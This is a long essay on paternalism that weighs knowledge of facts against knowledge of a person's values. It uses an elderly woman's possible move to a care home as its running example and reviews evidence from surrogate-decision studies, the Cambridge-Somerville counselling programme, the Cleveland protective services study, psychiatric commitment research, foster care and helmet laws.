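The social worker has dealt with hundreds of people who fell and knows far more than the woman about broken hips. But a good decision about the move also depends on what the woman cares about, such as how much she would mind eating to a timetable, or whether she would prefer a risky year at home to a safe one elsewhere. The social worker can be right about the falls and still choose worse if she is wrong about the woman's preferences.

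The relevant facts include how likely the woman is to fall again and how well people her age recover, while her values determine how much each outcome matters to her. Training and experience mostly improve a helper's knowledge of the facts. To learn her values, he has to ask her, watch how she lives, or guess.

### The argument from knowledge

Mill made the best-known version of this argument in the fourth chapter of *On Liberty*. He wrote that the most ordinary people have "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing" anyone else's when it comes to their own feelings and circumstances. He also thought that a person usually cares more about her own well-being than others do, except where there is a strong personal attachment. The woman's son may well be such an exception, but he can't know what it is like to be her just by loving her. The public is worse placed because it has to rely on general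 presumptions, which may be false or may not fit the case. Mill concluded that when the public interferes in purely personal conduct, it will probably do so wrongly and in the wrong place.

The economist Friedrich Hayek made a related argument about central planning in 1945. Much of the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among people who each know their own circumstances, like a shipper who knows which boats are about to sail half empty. A planner can't collect it as statistics, so Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the people who have it, who could learn what they need to know about everyone else from prices. Only part of this applies to the woman. She can't learn from prices how dangerous her stairs are, so she may need someone to explain it. But she knows that she tripped both times on the same loose carpet, which a neighbour has since nailed down, and the social worker's figures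 for people over eighty who have fallen twice don't include that.

Hayek's argument doesn't rule out all decisions made for others. *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024), an economic experiment on how people intervene in the choices of others who may know less, points out that markets themselves depend on legal norms that people have partly designed.

In *Escaping Paternalism* (2020), the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman turn both arguments against modern paternalists, who want to correct the mistakes that behavioural economists have found. To correct a mistake, a policymaker has to know what the person would choose without it, how large the mistake is, and how much she already does to protect herself from it. He also has to know how it interacts with her other mistakes, and how all of this varies from person to person. The woman may underestimate her risk of falling, for example, but she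 may also sleep downstairs and hold on to the furniture when she walks. A son who notices only what she says about the risk will correct a mistake that she has largely dealt with.

Defenders of paternalism reply that people make systematic errors in their own choices, so they can't be such good judges of their own interests. Some evidence comes from *What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2021), which reports an experiment in which people limited others' choices between smaller early payments and larger later ones, and also chose for themselves. When every payment came a week later, they took 31 cents less of the early money for themselves on average. Many economists explain this by present bias, a tendency to give too much weight to whatever is available immediately. The effect was small, but it is hard to see why delaying both payments by a week should matter to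 someone who simply prefers her money sooner.

Systematic errors are a problem for Mill, because a helper can predict them without knowing the person well. If nearly everyone saves too little for old age, a government can act without asking each citizen what she wants from retirement. But evidence that people make mistakes doesn't show that a helper would make fewer. To show that, one has to compare the person's errors with the helper's, including the helper's errors about what the person values.

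### A model of facts and values

A small model with invented numbers illustrates the comparison. Suppose the best amount of help for the woman, on some scale, is *f* + *v*, where *f* is a fact, such as how dangerous her stairs are, and *v* is a value, how much safety matters to her compared with everything else. If she gets an amount *a*, her loss is the squared error, (*a* − *f* − *v*)², so an error of two units causes four times the loss of an error of one.

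The woman knows *v* exactly. Her estimate of *f* is right on average, but its error has a variance of 9, so she typically misses by about 3. If everyone leaves her alone, her expected loss is 9.

Her son knows the facts better, and his error about them has a variance of only 1. But he has to guess what she values. His guess has a variance of 4, and it is also 2 units too high on average, because he thinks that safety matters more to her than it does. If his errors are independent, his expected loss when he overrides her is

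E[(*e*₁ + *e*₂ + 2)²] = 1 + 4 + 2² = 9,

where *e*₁ is his error about the fact and *e*₂ is the random part of his error about the value. His better knowledge of the facts saves 8 units, and his errors about her values cost 8, so overriding her is exactly as bad as leaving her alone.

He could also tell her what he knows about the stairs and let her decide. If she believes him, she combines his estimate with her own knowledge of what she values, and the expected loss falls to 1.

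| What happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| She decides alone | 9 |
| He overrides her | 9 |
| He overrides her with perfect knowledge of the facts | 8 |
| He overrides her after correcting his bias about her values | 5 |
| She moves her estimate of the fact halfway towards his | 2.5 |
| She accepts his estimate of the fact completely | 1 |
| She gives his estimate nine tenths of the weight and her own one tenth | 0.9 |

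The son can't get his loss below 8 by overriding her, however much he reads about falls. He would gain more by finding out what she wants. His advice also works if she doesn't trust him much, since she does far better than either of them alone even if she moves only halfway towards his estimate. She does best by giving her own estimate a little weight, because she may know something he doesn't, as with the carpet.

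Suppose the woman also makes a systematic error, underestimating the danger by 3 units on average. Her loss from deciding alone is then 9 + 3² = 18, which is more than her loss if her son overrides her. Behavioural economists have this situation in mind. But if he advises her instead and she believes him, her loss is still only 1, because she replaces her estimate of the danger with his.

The model also assumes that she knows her own values perfectly, and she may not. She has never lived in a care home and might like it more than she expects. If she is wrong about her values, the loss from advice she believes is 1 plus the average squared size of that error, while the loss from overriding her is 1 plus the 8 units that come from his errors about her values. So when she will believe his advice, overriding her can be better only if she misjudges her values more than he does. That can happen,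 for example in a severe depression, but his greater knowledge of hips is not evidence that it has.

In real decisions, facts and values do not always combine as neatly as they do in this model. The model also leaves out any distress the person feels at being overridden and any wrong done by overriding them.

### When advice fails

Sometimes there is no time to give advice. On Mill's bridge, the bystander has to choose between seizing the man and letting him walk on. The man is badly wrong about the bridge, and the bystander is probably right about what the man wants, since very few people want to fall into a river. Even a stranger would therefore probably help him by seizing him. The woman's son has weeks to talk to her, and her wishes are much harder to guess.

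An explanation can also fail because the person can't understand it. Someone with a high fever may be unable to follow an explanation of her treatment, and someone with dementia may not remember it long enough to use it. But some failures of understanding are the adviser's fault. If a social worker explains the risks quickly, in percentages, to a woman who has left her hearing aid upstairs, the social worker learns very little about whether the woman can understand them.

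Or the person may not trust the adviser. The woman might suspect that her son wants to sell the house, or remember that he once told her she was going into hospital "just for tests". Even if she thinks he is honest, she may discount what he says because she expects him to exaggerate out of worry, and he can respond by exaggerating more.

Economists have studied this problem in companies, where a manager must choose between asking a better-informed employee for advice and letting him decide. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed that the manager does better to let the employee decide as long as their conflict of interest is not too large compared with her uncertainty.

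The standard model of strategic advice, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, illustrates this. Suppose a woman needs between 0 and 10 hours of help a week, with every amount equally likely, and only her son knows how many. He always wants her to have one hour more than she needs, and she knows this. As before, her loss is the square of the error.

1. If she ignores him and takes 5 hours, her expected loss is about 8.3.
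2. If she asks him for a number, he has a reason to add an hour, so she subtracts one, so he adds another. In the end, he can credibly tell her only whether she needs less than 3 hours or more. She takes 1.5 hours in the first case and 6.5 in the second, and her expected loss is about 3.1.
3. If she lets him decide, she gets exactly one hour too many, and her loss is 1.

Here the son's bias does more damage to his advice than it would to his decision. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the person who delegates worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. In Dessein's model, the person chooses whether to hand over the decision. The result therefore gives the woman a reason to let her son deal with the bank or arrange the carers, but gives him no reason to take over after she has refused.

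The result also depends on assumptions that fit her case badly. As Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) point out in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, Dessein assumes that everyone knows how biased the adviser is, that the adviser is fully informed, and that the person being advised has no private knowledge. The woman has private knowledge of her own values, and perhaps neither she nor her son knows how far his worry distorts his judgement. When assumptions like these fail, advice can be better than delegation. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, in *Accept or Reject*, study yes-or-no decisions, like the woman's when she is offered a room. They find that informative advice leads to the same outcome as delegation if the person deciding has no information of her own, and can do better if she has some, as the woman does.

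People can also delegate part of a decision. In the game that Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof designed, a manager must pick one of three projects, and only the worker knows which is best. They usually, but not always, want the same project. If the chance that they agree is above 70 per cent, a manager who delegates should let the worker choose freely. Between about 52 and 70 per cent, she should rule out the project that he would pick against her interests and let him choose from the other two. Below that, she should leave him no choice. The woman could similarly tell her son to arrange whatever help he likes as long as she stays in her house.

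When Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof had people play this game in a laboratory, the managers who delegated did impose tighter limits when interests were less aligned. But many managers preferred to keep the decision and ask for advice. Asking for advice worked better than simple versions of the theory predict, because workers almost always told the truth when their interests matched the manager's and distorted it mainly when they didn't. A son who agrees with his mother about most things may therefore advise her well, although she should be more careful about his advice on the house.

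### How well relatives predict what someone would want

The son might reply that he has known his mother all his life and doesn't need to guess her values. Medical researchers have tested this claim in surrogates, who are supposed to choose the treatment a patient would have chosen. In a typical study, researchers describe a hypothetical illness, such as a coma with a small chance of recovery, to a patient who can still make her own decisions. They ask whether she would want a particular treatment, and separately ask her surrogate to predict her answer. Both hear the same description, so most of the surrogate's mistakes are about what she wants.

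In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler combined 16 studies that compared patients' treatment choices in imaginary cases with their surrogates' predictions. The studies covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 paired answers. The surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or had already discussed her wishes with them. Meeker and Jezewski's 2005 review of 51 studies of families making decisions for dying relatives also found that surrogates' accuracy in imaginary cases was low to moderate.

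Random guessing would be right half the time on a question with two answers, so 68 per cent accuracy is not impressive for surrogates, who are often the patient's husband, wife or child. But it would be unfair to expect 100 per cent, because patients asked about hypothetical illnesses sometimes change their own answers. The average also mixes easy cases with hard ones. A son may be sure that his mother would want antibiotics for pneumonia but have no idea whether she would accept a feeding tube after a stroke.

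In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, the same researchers, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), later tested whether a very simple statistical rule could do as well as surrogates. The rule assumed that patients want life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise do not. It used no knowledge of the individual patient, yet it was about as accurate as the surrogates. This challenges relatives' claims to special insight, and also Mill's criticism of general presumptions, since here a general presumption did as well as a family member. But the rule was compared only with relatives, so the result gives no reason to prefer a prediction to the patient's own answer when she can give one.

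Many people would rather have a relative decide for them than a formula, even if the formula is right just as often, because they want more from a surrogate than accuracy.

### Helpers who want others to share their ideals

Early in *On Liberty*, Mill wrote that each person feels everybody should act as he, and those he sympathises with, would like them to act. He thought nobody admits to himself that his standard for judging them is only his own liking.

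In Cologne in 2018, Ambuehl and colleagues tested something close to this by asking 303 people to decide which options a stranger would have. One set of options was €15 in six months, €3 today plus €10 in six months, or €5 today plus €1 in six months. The participants could leave all three available or withhold one or two. They gained nothing from limiting the stranger's choice, and they could write him a message or mark an option as a bad idea at no cost. The stranger would see the amounts and dates, so the participants knew no important fact that he didn't.

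Participants withheld the least patient option 33 per cent of the time and the most patient one only 5 per cent of the time. About 38 per cent of them never withheld anything. Most of those who intervened meant well. In 65 per cent of the cases where they limited the stranger's options, they said he was better off with the smaller set. One participant said he wanted to protect the stranger "from himself".

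Participants who had been more patient when making similar choices for themselves several days earlier were stricter with others. Among people who intervened, the most patient allowed the stranger about €1 less in early money than the least patient did. If participants had been trying to save others from weaknesses they had themselves, the impatient ones should have been stricter, as a smoker might hide cigarettes from his children. Instead, participants acted as if others ought to share their ideals.

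Participants did not seem to be correcting present bias either. Delaying all the payments by a week removes the temptation of immediate money, so anyone worried about that temptation should have become more lenient. Participants became slightly stricter, though this could have been chance. In another version, each stranger had his own fixed rate for converting one of the two payments into euros, so there was no preference to disapprove of. Participants then imposed limits that they thought helpful in 12 per cent of rounds, compared with 26 per cent in the main version.

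Your own preferences are some evidence about those of a stranger you know nothing about, but the participants relied on theirs too heavily. Although all of them were predicting the same people's choices, the least patient expected strangers to take about €1.30 more in early money than the most patient expected. As a result, patient participants often failed to see how much they were restricting others. In the most patient quarter of those who intervened, 29.5 per cent underestimated how often their limits would change someone's choice, compared with 9 per cent in the least patient quarter.

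People who left a stranger free to choose were no better at guessing what was good for him. When Ambuehl and colleagues made everyone pick a single option for the stranger, those who had never withheld any options projected their own patience onto him about as much as the rest did. They had deferred to him because they thought the choice was his, and this protected him from their mistaken ideas about him.

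The stakes were a few euros, and the participants knew almost nothing about the people whose options they controlled, whereas a son knows his mother far better. But learning more about a stranger changed participants' choices only slightly. They were about 30 cents stricter with an impatient stranger who often regretted his decisions than with one who was happy being impatient. The results also matched opinions about real policies: people who drank less were more in favour of higher alcohol taxes in a neighbouring country. So a very cautious son should be especially suspicious of his feeling that his mother would prefer to be safe.

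### Fear of blame

Honest helpers can also go wrong because they risk more blame for some outcomes than for others. If the social worker leaves the woman at home and she dies on the stairs, there may be an inquiry into why nobody acted after two falls. If the woman moves and slowly loses her strength and her friends, there will probably be no inquiry, and the social worker may never hear about it. The social worker therefore has a personal reason to recommend the move even when she thinks moving and staying are about equally risky for the woman. Doctors do the same when they order a test mainly so that nobody can accuse them of missing something, a practice known as defensive medicine.

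People can intervene to avoid blame without being consciously selfish. The social worker may honestly believe that the stairs are more dangerous than they are, because that mistake would harm her least. In the model, if fear of blame raises the son's bias from 2 to 3, the expected loss from overriding his mother rises from 9 to 14. Better information about falls can't offset that increase, since even perfect knowledge of the facts reduces the loss by only 1.

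Blame can also push helpers the other way. People often judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm allowed by doing nothing, and a surgeon may fear a lawsuit for operating more than one for waiting. Whether helpers are more afraid of acting or of doing nothing depends on what others expect of them. Social workers and care homes have a duty to keep people safe, so doing nothing looks like a failure. A care home that locks its garden door will rarely have to justify keeping residents from their walks.

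Relatives who decide for a patient risk their own guilt as well as blame from others. HealthDay's *Proxy Decision Makers May Have Lasting Emotional Burden* reports a 2011 review by David Wendler and Annette Rid of 40 studies with 2,854 surrogates. Many surrogates suffered emotionally for months after making treatment decisions, and some for years. A son who expects to feel guilty for years if his mother falls may choose the option he could most easily forgive himself for, while believing it is what she would want.

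Strong feelings can also distort a relative's view of the facts. MDedge's *Surrogates' Emotions Influence Decisions Made for Critically Ill* describes a study in which Dr Zier and his colleagues found that surrogates tended to interpret doctors' forecasts too optimistically. Some surrogates said that no doctor could predict survival accurately. The researchers replied that such doubts would produce random errors, whereas these errors were mostly optimistic. But they overlooked that someone who distrusts a very grim forecast has some reason to expect a result closer to average, which would be more hopeful. They are still right to worry that an over-optimistic surrogate may choose treatment that suits his own needs and doesn't reflect the patient's values.

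A frightened son is likely to exaggerate both how dangerous the stairs are and how much his mother cares about safety. The model assumed that these two errors were independent. If their random parts have a correlation of 0.5, the expected loss from overriding her rises from 9 to 11, even though he is no worse at judging either the danger or her concern for safety.

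## What happened when well-meant interventions were followed up for years?

If a son moves his mother to a care home and she dies two years later, he won't know whether the move shortened or lengthened her life. Researchers can get closer to an answer by following many people who received help and similar people who did not. In three such studies, the earliest from the 1930s and the latest from 2025, the people who received help did worse in some important ways. None of the three results is certain, and in other cases people did better because someone overrode them or their parents.

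### Five years of friendly visits

In the 1930s Richard Clarke Cabot, a physician who taught social ethics at Harvard, set up a programme to keep boys in Cambridge and Somerville, Massachusetts, from becoming criminals. He thought a steady adult friend could improve a boy's character and strengthen his family. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019) report in *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality 72 Years* that paid counsellors visited the boys about twice a month, for five and a half years on average. The counsellors took them on trips, taught them reading and arithmetic, encouraged them to go to church and summer camp, and advised their parents. The boys were between 5 and 13 when the programme began. Some had already played truant or stolen things, but the organisers also chose a similar number of average boys so that taking part wouldn't mark anyone as a troublemaker.

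This was unrequested help rather than coercion. Schools had put most of the boys forward, but Welsh and colleagues describe nothing that forced them to take part, and the organisers left out some who wouldn't cooperate. It was hardly paternalism on Dworkin's definition, since the counsellors didn't interfere with anyone's liberty. The programme therefore offers evidence on whether well-meant help does damage, but not on whether overriding people's choices does.

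Psychologists matched 650 boys into 325 pairs by health, temperament, family and behaviour. They tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would get a counsellor, and the other got no special help. In 1942 wartime shortages forced the organisers to drop 72 pairs, which left 253.

Researchers who checked on the boys in 1948 and 1956 found no effect on crime. In the 1973 review *Is casework effective?*, Fischer notes that the counsellors believed they had helped more of the boys than the records suggested.

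In the late 1970s the criminologist Joan McCord traced the men, by then about 47. About two thirds of those who answered her questions said the programme had helped them, and some thought they would have turned to crime without it. But in *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects* (1978) and later work, she reported that the counselled men had done worse than their partners. They were more likely to have committed at least two crimes, to show signs of alcoholism or mental illness, and to have high blood pressure or heart trouble. Their jobs carried less prestige, and more of them had died before 35.

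McCord compared the men on many outcomes, so a few differences would turn up by chance even if the counselling had done nothing. Chance differences should favour the counselled men about as often as their partners, but all six went against the counselled men. Still, the six findings aren't independent evidence, because a man who drinks heavily is also more likely to have a criminal record and a poor job.

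The coin toss wasn't perfect either. Forty boys were brothers, and the organisers put each of them in whichever group the first brother had drawn. The psychologists also matched eight boys after the programme had started. When the organisers dropped some pairs in 1942, they chose them partly by how well the boy with the counsellor was cooperating. If anything, that should have made the programme look better, because the boys who kept their counsellors had been selected for cooperation and their partners had not.

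McCord suggested several ways the friendly visits could have harmed the boys. They might have come to depend on outside help and then lost it when the programme ended in 1945, much as Schulz's care home residents lost their visitors. The counsellors might have raised their hopes too high, or taught them middle-class values that didn't suit the lives they went on to lead. The boys might also have concluded from the attention that something was wrong with them.

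In later work, McCord and her colleagues suggested the summer camps as a cause, because boys who went more than once did especially badly compared with their partners. Troubled boys who spend weeks together may admire and copy one another's misbehaviour. This explanation has more evidence than the others. But the counsellors decided who went to camp, and might have sent the boys who were already getting into trouble.

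Welsh and colleagues went back to the records when the men were old and found that 446 of the 506 had died by the end of 2017. In the 235 pairs where they could trace both men, 220 of the counselled men and 210 of the men paired with them had died, a relative risk of 1.05 (95 per cent interval 0.99 to 1.11). They concluded that the effect on mortality McCord had seen in middle age did not persist.

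That comparison could hardly have come out differently, because everyone eventually dies and the relative risk then reaches 1 whatever the programme did. Even if all 235 counselled men had died, it would have been only 1.12. How early the men died is a more useful measure. Welsh and colleagues estimated that, at any given age, the counselled men died at a rate 18 per cent higher than the others, with an interval from 2 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher. The programme may have had no effect on how long they lived, or it may have shortened their lives noticeably.

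The evidence for early deaths was weak from the start. In the two groups of 253 men, 18 of those counselled and 14 of the others died before they were 40. But the 2019 follow-up covered only deaths, so it did not change McCord's findings on crime, drinking and mental illness.

Other programmes of this kind also disappointed the people who ran them. Fischer found eleven American studies that compared professional social workers' clients with a control group. In nine, the professionals made no clear positive difference, and in the other two the design or analysis was too poor to tell. In slightly under half of the eleven, he also found signs that some clients had got worse or had improved more slowly than the control group. In one programme for very bright children from poor families, half of the participants declined on an overall measure, compared with 38 per cent of the control group. Among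 the Black children, 8 of the 14 participants declined, while only one in the control group did. The Puerto Rican children showed the opposite pattern, so the two results cancelled out.

An average effect of zero can therefore occur when an intervention helps some people and harms others. But with groups this small, apparent harm to one group may be due to chance, because a researcher who divides the children up in enough ways will eventually find a group that did badly.

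### Protecting old people in Cleveland

One of Fischer's eleven studies is much closer to the case of the woman and her son. In the mid-1960s, Margaret Blenkner and her colleagues at the Benjamin Rose Institute, a voluntary agency in Cleveland, Ohio, studied 164 older people who lived outside institutions and had difficulty looking after themselves. For a year, experienced caseworkers gave 76 of them intensive help, aiming to do "whatever is necessary to meet the needs of the situation". Cases averaged about 32 contacts each. The other 88 got the ordinary services from agencies in the city.

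It is hard to say how many of the 76 people in the study the caseworkers overrode. Anetzberger writes in *Intervening on Behalf of Dependent Elder Abuse Victims* that protective services in this period put safety before freedom and could include having a guardian make a client's decisions. The people in the study were also mentally impaired to some degree. They probably included some who welcomed the help, some who couldn't decide, and some who refused it and got it anyway.

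Accounts differ on how Blenkner formed the two groups. Wolf (2003), in *Elder Abuse and Neglect*, says she matched people who received protective services with others who received traditional ones. Fischer says she assigned them at random, and Weissert, Cready and Pawelak (2005) also list the project as randomised, with the same numbers in each group. Fischer is more likely to be right, since he was summarising the research two years after Blenkner published it, whereas Wolf was covering decades of history in a short talk. The method matters because people matched on age and health may still differ in unmeasured ways, such as how close they are to a crisis.

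By the end of the year, the caseworkers had improved people's surroundings, got them more practical help and taken some strain off those around them, but had made no clear difference to most other outcomes. Fischer attributes most of the apparent gains to more of the people they served having moved into institutions. These early results led Blenkner's team to consider whether intensive help speeds up decline. When they looked again after five years, significantly more of the people who had received the intensive service had entered an institution, and significantly more had died.

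A caseworker who sees someone 32 times will notice more unlit stoves and unpaid bills than one who sees her twice, and a place in a care home is an obvious remedy. Moving might then have harmed people by taking away familiar rooms, neighbours and daily tasks. But the choice of who moved was not random. If the caseworkers mostly placed people whose health was already failing, illness could have caused both the moves and the deaths.

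Anetzberger reports that Dunkle and colleagues questioned the study's design and methods in 1983, and she regards its findings as questionable. The small sample alone is a reason for caution, because when 164 people are divided at random, one group can easily end up with more of the very ill. If about half the people die, the gap between groups of this size must be about 15 percentage points to be statistically significant. A study that can detect only very large differences will tend to exaggerate any it detects.

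Later research on similar services has been larger but not randomized. In *Adult protective service use and nursing home placement*, Lachs and colleagues (2002) found that older people referred to the authorities for self-neglect entered nursing homes at about 5.2 times the rate of people without a referral, after adjustment for medical and social differences. For people referred because of mistreatment, the rate was 4.0 times that of people without a referral. A referral predicted nursing home placement more strongly than any medical, functional or social factor in the analysis.

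An earlier study by Lachs and his colleagues followed older people for 13 years. Wolf writes that 40 per cent of those never reported to protective services were still alive at the end, compared with 9 per cent of those reported as abused. She was struck by the similarity to the Cleveland results and suggested that the intervention itself might be a factor.

The service might be to blame, but a simpler explanation is that the people it served were already at higher risk. The National Institute on Aging, which funded the research on deaths, reported that mistreated older people were three times as likely to die as others, even after adjustment for chronic illness and social factors. Mistreatment could have raised their risk before any social worker arrived. A woman whose neighbours report her because she has stopped eating is also already more likely than most to need a nursing home. To find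 out what the service did, researchers would have to compare her with someone in the same condition whom nobody reported.

The Cleveland study is still the only one of these with a proper control group, so the son should take it seriously. It gives him reason to doubt that moving his mother will make her live longer, but it is too weak to show that moving her would shorten her life.

### The next available doctor

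In Pennsylvania, someone who thinks a relative or neighbour has become dangerous because of mental illness can ring a public hotline. If an official agrees there is cause for concern, the police take the person to a hospital emergency department, where a doctor decides whether to commit them. The doctor can order a stay of up to five days, and a court can extend it. Emanuel and colleagues studied 16,630 first evaluations of adults under 65, carried out between 2014 and 2023 in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. Doctors committed 78 per cent of the people evaluated.

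These doctors were overriding people, since Emanuel and colleagues left out patients who agreed to go into hospital. But they weren't always acting paternalistically. In 47 per cent of cases, the concerns included danger to others, and confining someone to protect others isn't done for that person's own good. Some patients were probably also too ill to make an informed choice, and a soft paternalist would not object in principle to overriding them.

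Doctors try to admit the patients in most danger, so comparing the people who went to hospital with those who went home would be misleading. Emanuel and colleagues avoided this problem by using the fact that patients don't choose their doctor.

1. When a doctor finishes a case, she takes the most urgent one waiting. Which of the doctors on duty sees a given patient is therefore close to chance.
2. Some doctors commit far more people than others. Towards the lenient end of the range they commit 64 per cent of those they evaluate, and towards the strict end 93 per cent.
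3. Imagine 1,000 patients who see lenient doctors and 1,000 similar patients who see strict ones. The lenient doctors commit 640 and the strict doctors 930, so the outcome depends on the doctor for about 290 people.
4. Suppose three more patients die in the strict doctors' group. The choice of doctor made no difference to anyone outside the 290, so the extra deaths must have occurred among them. Three in 290 is about one in a hundred.

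The deaths in this example are invented, but the real calculation works in much the same way. It compares only doctors who worked at the same hospital in the same month and at the same time of day.

This method cannot show how commitment affects patients whom every doctor would commit, such as someone who has just tried to jump from a bridge and says he will try again. It applies only to patients about whom doctors would disagree, who make up about 43 per cent of those evaluated, by Emanuel and colleagues' estimate. It also assumes that strict doctors would commit everyone whom lenient doctors would, plus some others, and that the doctor affects what happens to a patient only through the decision to commit. The last assumption is plausible here because a different team treats the patient on the ward and decides whether to ask for a longer stay. Patients' recorded characteristics helped to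 predict whether they went to hospital, but not whether they saw a strict doctor, as one would expect if doctors were assigned by chance.

| Within three months of the evaluation | Judgement-call patients if released | Judgement-call patients if committed |
|---|---|---|
| Died by suicide or overdose | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Charged with a violent crime | 3.3% | 5.9% |

For every thousand such patients, commitment led to about ten more deaths and 26 more people facing a violent-crime charge. So it seems to have failed to protect either the patients or other people. Deaths from natural causes did not increase. A plain comparison of all committed and released patients shows no clear difference in either outcome. Emanuel and colleagues point out that this could happen if hospitalization helps the patients whom every doctor would commit but harms the doubtful cases.

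The researchers looked for the cause in what patients lost while they were in hospital. More than half of the patients had held a job in the year before the evaluation, and few get a chance to ring their employer before they are admitted. In the next quarter, commitment reduced earnings by $1,128, or about 19 per cent of what employed patients had been earning. Among people who hadn't used a homeless shelter in the past year, it raised the share who used one in the following month by 1.5 percentage points. Commitment did not increase patients' use of outpatient care or the rate at which they filled their prescriptions, so it brought no lasting treatment to offset the disruption.

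Lost earnings can't be the whole explanation. Emanuel and colleagues found no significant fall in earnings among patients who stayed five days or less, yet suicide and overdose deaths rose in that group too. The pattern of deaths also doesn't fit well with drug users losing their tolerance in hospital and then taking their old dose. Overdoses of that kind should come soon after release, but the gap in deaths widened over several months and also appeared among patients with no diagnosed drug problem. The researchers could not measure other effects that patients and psychiatrists had described to them, such as broken friendships or the difficulty of returning to one's own routine after staff have decided when to eat and sleep.

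Allegheny County commits a high proportion of the people it evaluates. In 2012 a mentally ill man opened fire at a psychiatric hospital in Pittsburgh, and fear of being blamed for another such attack may have made doctors there more cautious. Doctors elsewhere might therefore readily send home the people who are doubtful cases in Pittsburgh. In a county that commits far fewer people, the doubtful cases would be more seriously ill and might benefit from a hospital stay. The study also left out anyone over 64, partly because carers often have a say in whether older people are committed.

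The Federal Reserve Bank of New York published the paper in July 2025 as preliminary findings, and it still contains slips. One passage gives 2.6 percentage points as the rise in violent-crime charges when a doctor is ten points more likely to commit patients. If that were correct, the effect of commitment itself would be more than ten times as large as the paper states elsewhere. The smaller figure is almost certainly right, since it fits the claim that the risk nearly doubled. The estimate for deaths also deserves some caution, because it depends on a small number of them and many of the checks on smaller groups of patients were too imprecise to be conclusive.

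### Where overriding people helped

Economists have used the same method to study foster care. Child protection investigators who believe a child is in danger at home can recommend removal, which overrides the parents and often the child. Some investigators do this more readily than others, and Illinois assigned investigators to families by rota. Doyle (2007) compared children who happened to get stricter or more lenient investigators. In doubtful cases, children who stayed at home tended to have better outcomes in juvenile delinquency, teenage motherhood and employment, especially if they were older. Doyle warned that his estimates were large enough to call for caution.

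Max Gross and Jason Baron reached the opposite conclusion in Michigan. In *Temporary Stays and Persistent Gains* (2022), they found that foster care made children in doubtful cases safer and improved their results at school. The gains appeared after the children had left foster care, when most were living with their parents again. Gross and Baron concluded that the parents had probably changed while their children were away.

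The two studies are compatible, because they cover different places, periods and outcomes. A child might do better at school next year and still be no less likely to end up in court at seventeen. The length of the stay may also matter. If removal gives parents a year to stop drinking and the child then returns home, it could do good that a childhood spent with strangers would not. But neither study randomly assigned children to long or short stays, so this is only a plausible explanation for the difference.

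Laws that require motorcyclists to wear helmets override people's choices more openly. American states have adopted and repealed such laws at different times, so researchers can compare deaths before and after. The economist Thomas Dee did this in *Motorcycle Helmets and Traffic Safety* (2009) and estimated that the laws reduced deaths among motorcyclists by 27 per cent. He also looked at crashes in which only one of two people on a motorcycle wore a helmet. Both were in the same crash at the same speed, so a difference in their death rates is unlikely to reflect careful people choosing helmets. Wearing a helmet reduced the risk of death by 34 per cent.

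If about half of all riders would wear a helmet without a law, getting the rest to wear one would reduce deaths by about 20 per cent, not 27. The difference could be chance, or the laws may also have put some people off riding. Someone who sells his motorcycle because he hates helmets is safer, but he has lost something he enjoyed, and a count of deaths doesn't include that loss. Even so, the evidence that these laws save lives is much stronger than the evidence that counselling or protective services harmed anyone.

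### What separated the good results from the bad

Coercion doesn't explain the difference in outcomes. The counsellors in Massachusetts forced nobody, and the boys they counselled may have ended up worse off, while helmet laws impose fines and save many lives. Good intentions don't explain it either, since everyone involved seems to have had them. The recipients' own opinions would have been misleading, because many of the counselled men were grateful and many motorcyclists resent the law.

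A more promising explanation is how much of the person's life the intervention disturbed. A rider who wears a helmet keeps the same job, home and friends. A patient who spends two weeks in hospital may lose all three, and so may an old person who moves into an institution. Removing a child from home disturbs nearly everything in the child's life, but in Michigan most of the children returned home. A helper who looks only at the immediate danger will easily overlook the benefits the person got from her ordinary life.

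The interventions also relied on different kinds of knowledge. A helmet protects any rider's skull in the same way, so a legislature needs to know little about individual riders except that most of them want to survive a crash. Whether a boy gains from five years of visits depends on what he thinks of his visitor, what his friends think, and how he feels when the visits stop. Cabot could not have known any of this in advance, and if the visits did any damage, his counsellors didn't notice it while they were seeing the boys every fortnight.

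Whether an intervention does more good than harm also depends on how much danger the person is in without it. Someone about to kill himself has so much to gain from a few days in hospital that the stay may be worth it even if he loses his job. Someone whom half the doctors would send home has less to gain and just as much to lose. An intervention can therefore help the people it was designed for but start to do harm as officials extend it to milder cases. This may have happened in Allegheny County, though Emanuel and colleagues could not measure the effect on the patients whom every doctor would have committed.

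By these standards, moving the woman to a care home looks unwise. It would disrupt almost every part of her life, its success depends on things about her that her son may not know, and her two falls suggest that she is in some danger but not about to die. Adding a second rail to her stairs would disrupt very little and work in much the same way for anyone with weak legs.

These explanations are guesses based on a handful of cases, made after the results were known. Someone who had seen only the Illinois figures would probably have advised Michigan to leave more children at home, and would have had good evidence for that advice.

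## Why did some harmful treatments go on for decades?

A social worker who moves the woman into a care home will probably close her file within a few months, and may never hear that the woman later stopped walking. An expert can do this kind of harm hundreds of times without finding out, just as the counsellors in Cambridge and Somerville noticed nothing wrong with the boys they visited. In each of the four cases below, doctors or officials continued a practice for decades. Two were treatments that have largely disappeared, one was a government policy that has ended, and doctors still disagree about the fourth.

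### Lobotomy

In November 1935 the Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz began treating mental patients by having a surgeon destroy some connections between their frontal lobes and the rest of the brain. The operation was usually called leucotomy in Britain and lobotomy in America. Moniz believed that these patients suffered from fixed ideas, sustained by fixed connections between brain cells. After the first twenty operations, he reported that 35 per cent of the patients were cured, 35 per cent had improved and the rest were unchanged. He had followed the earliest patients for three months at most and the later ones for one month, as the psychiatrist Ashley Robin notes in *A Controlled Study of Leucotomy*.

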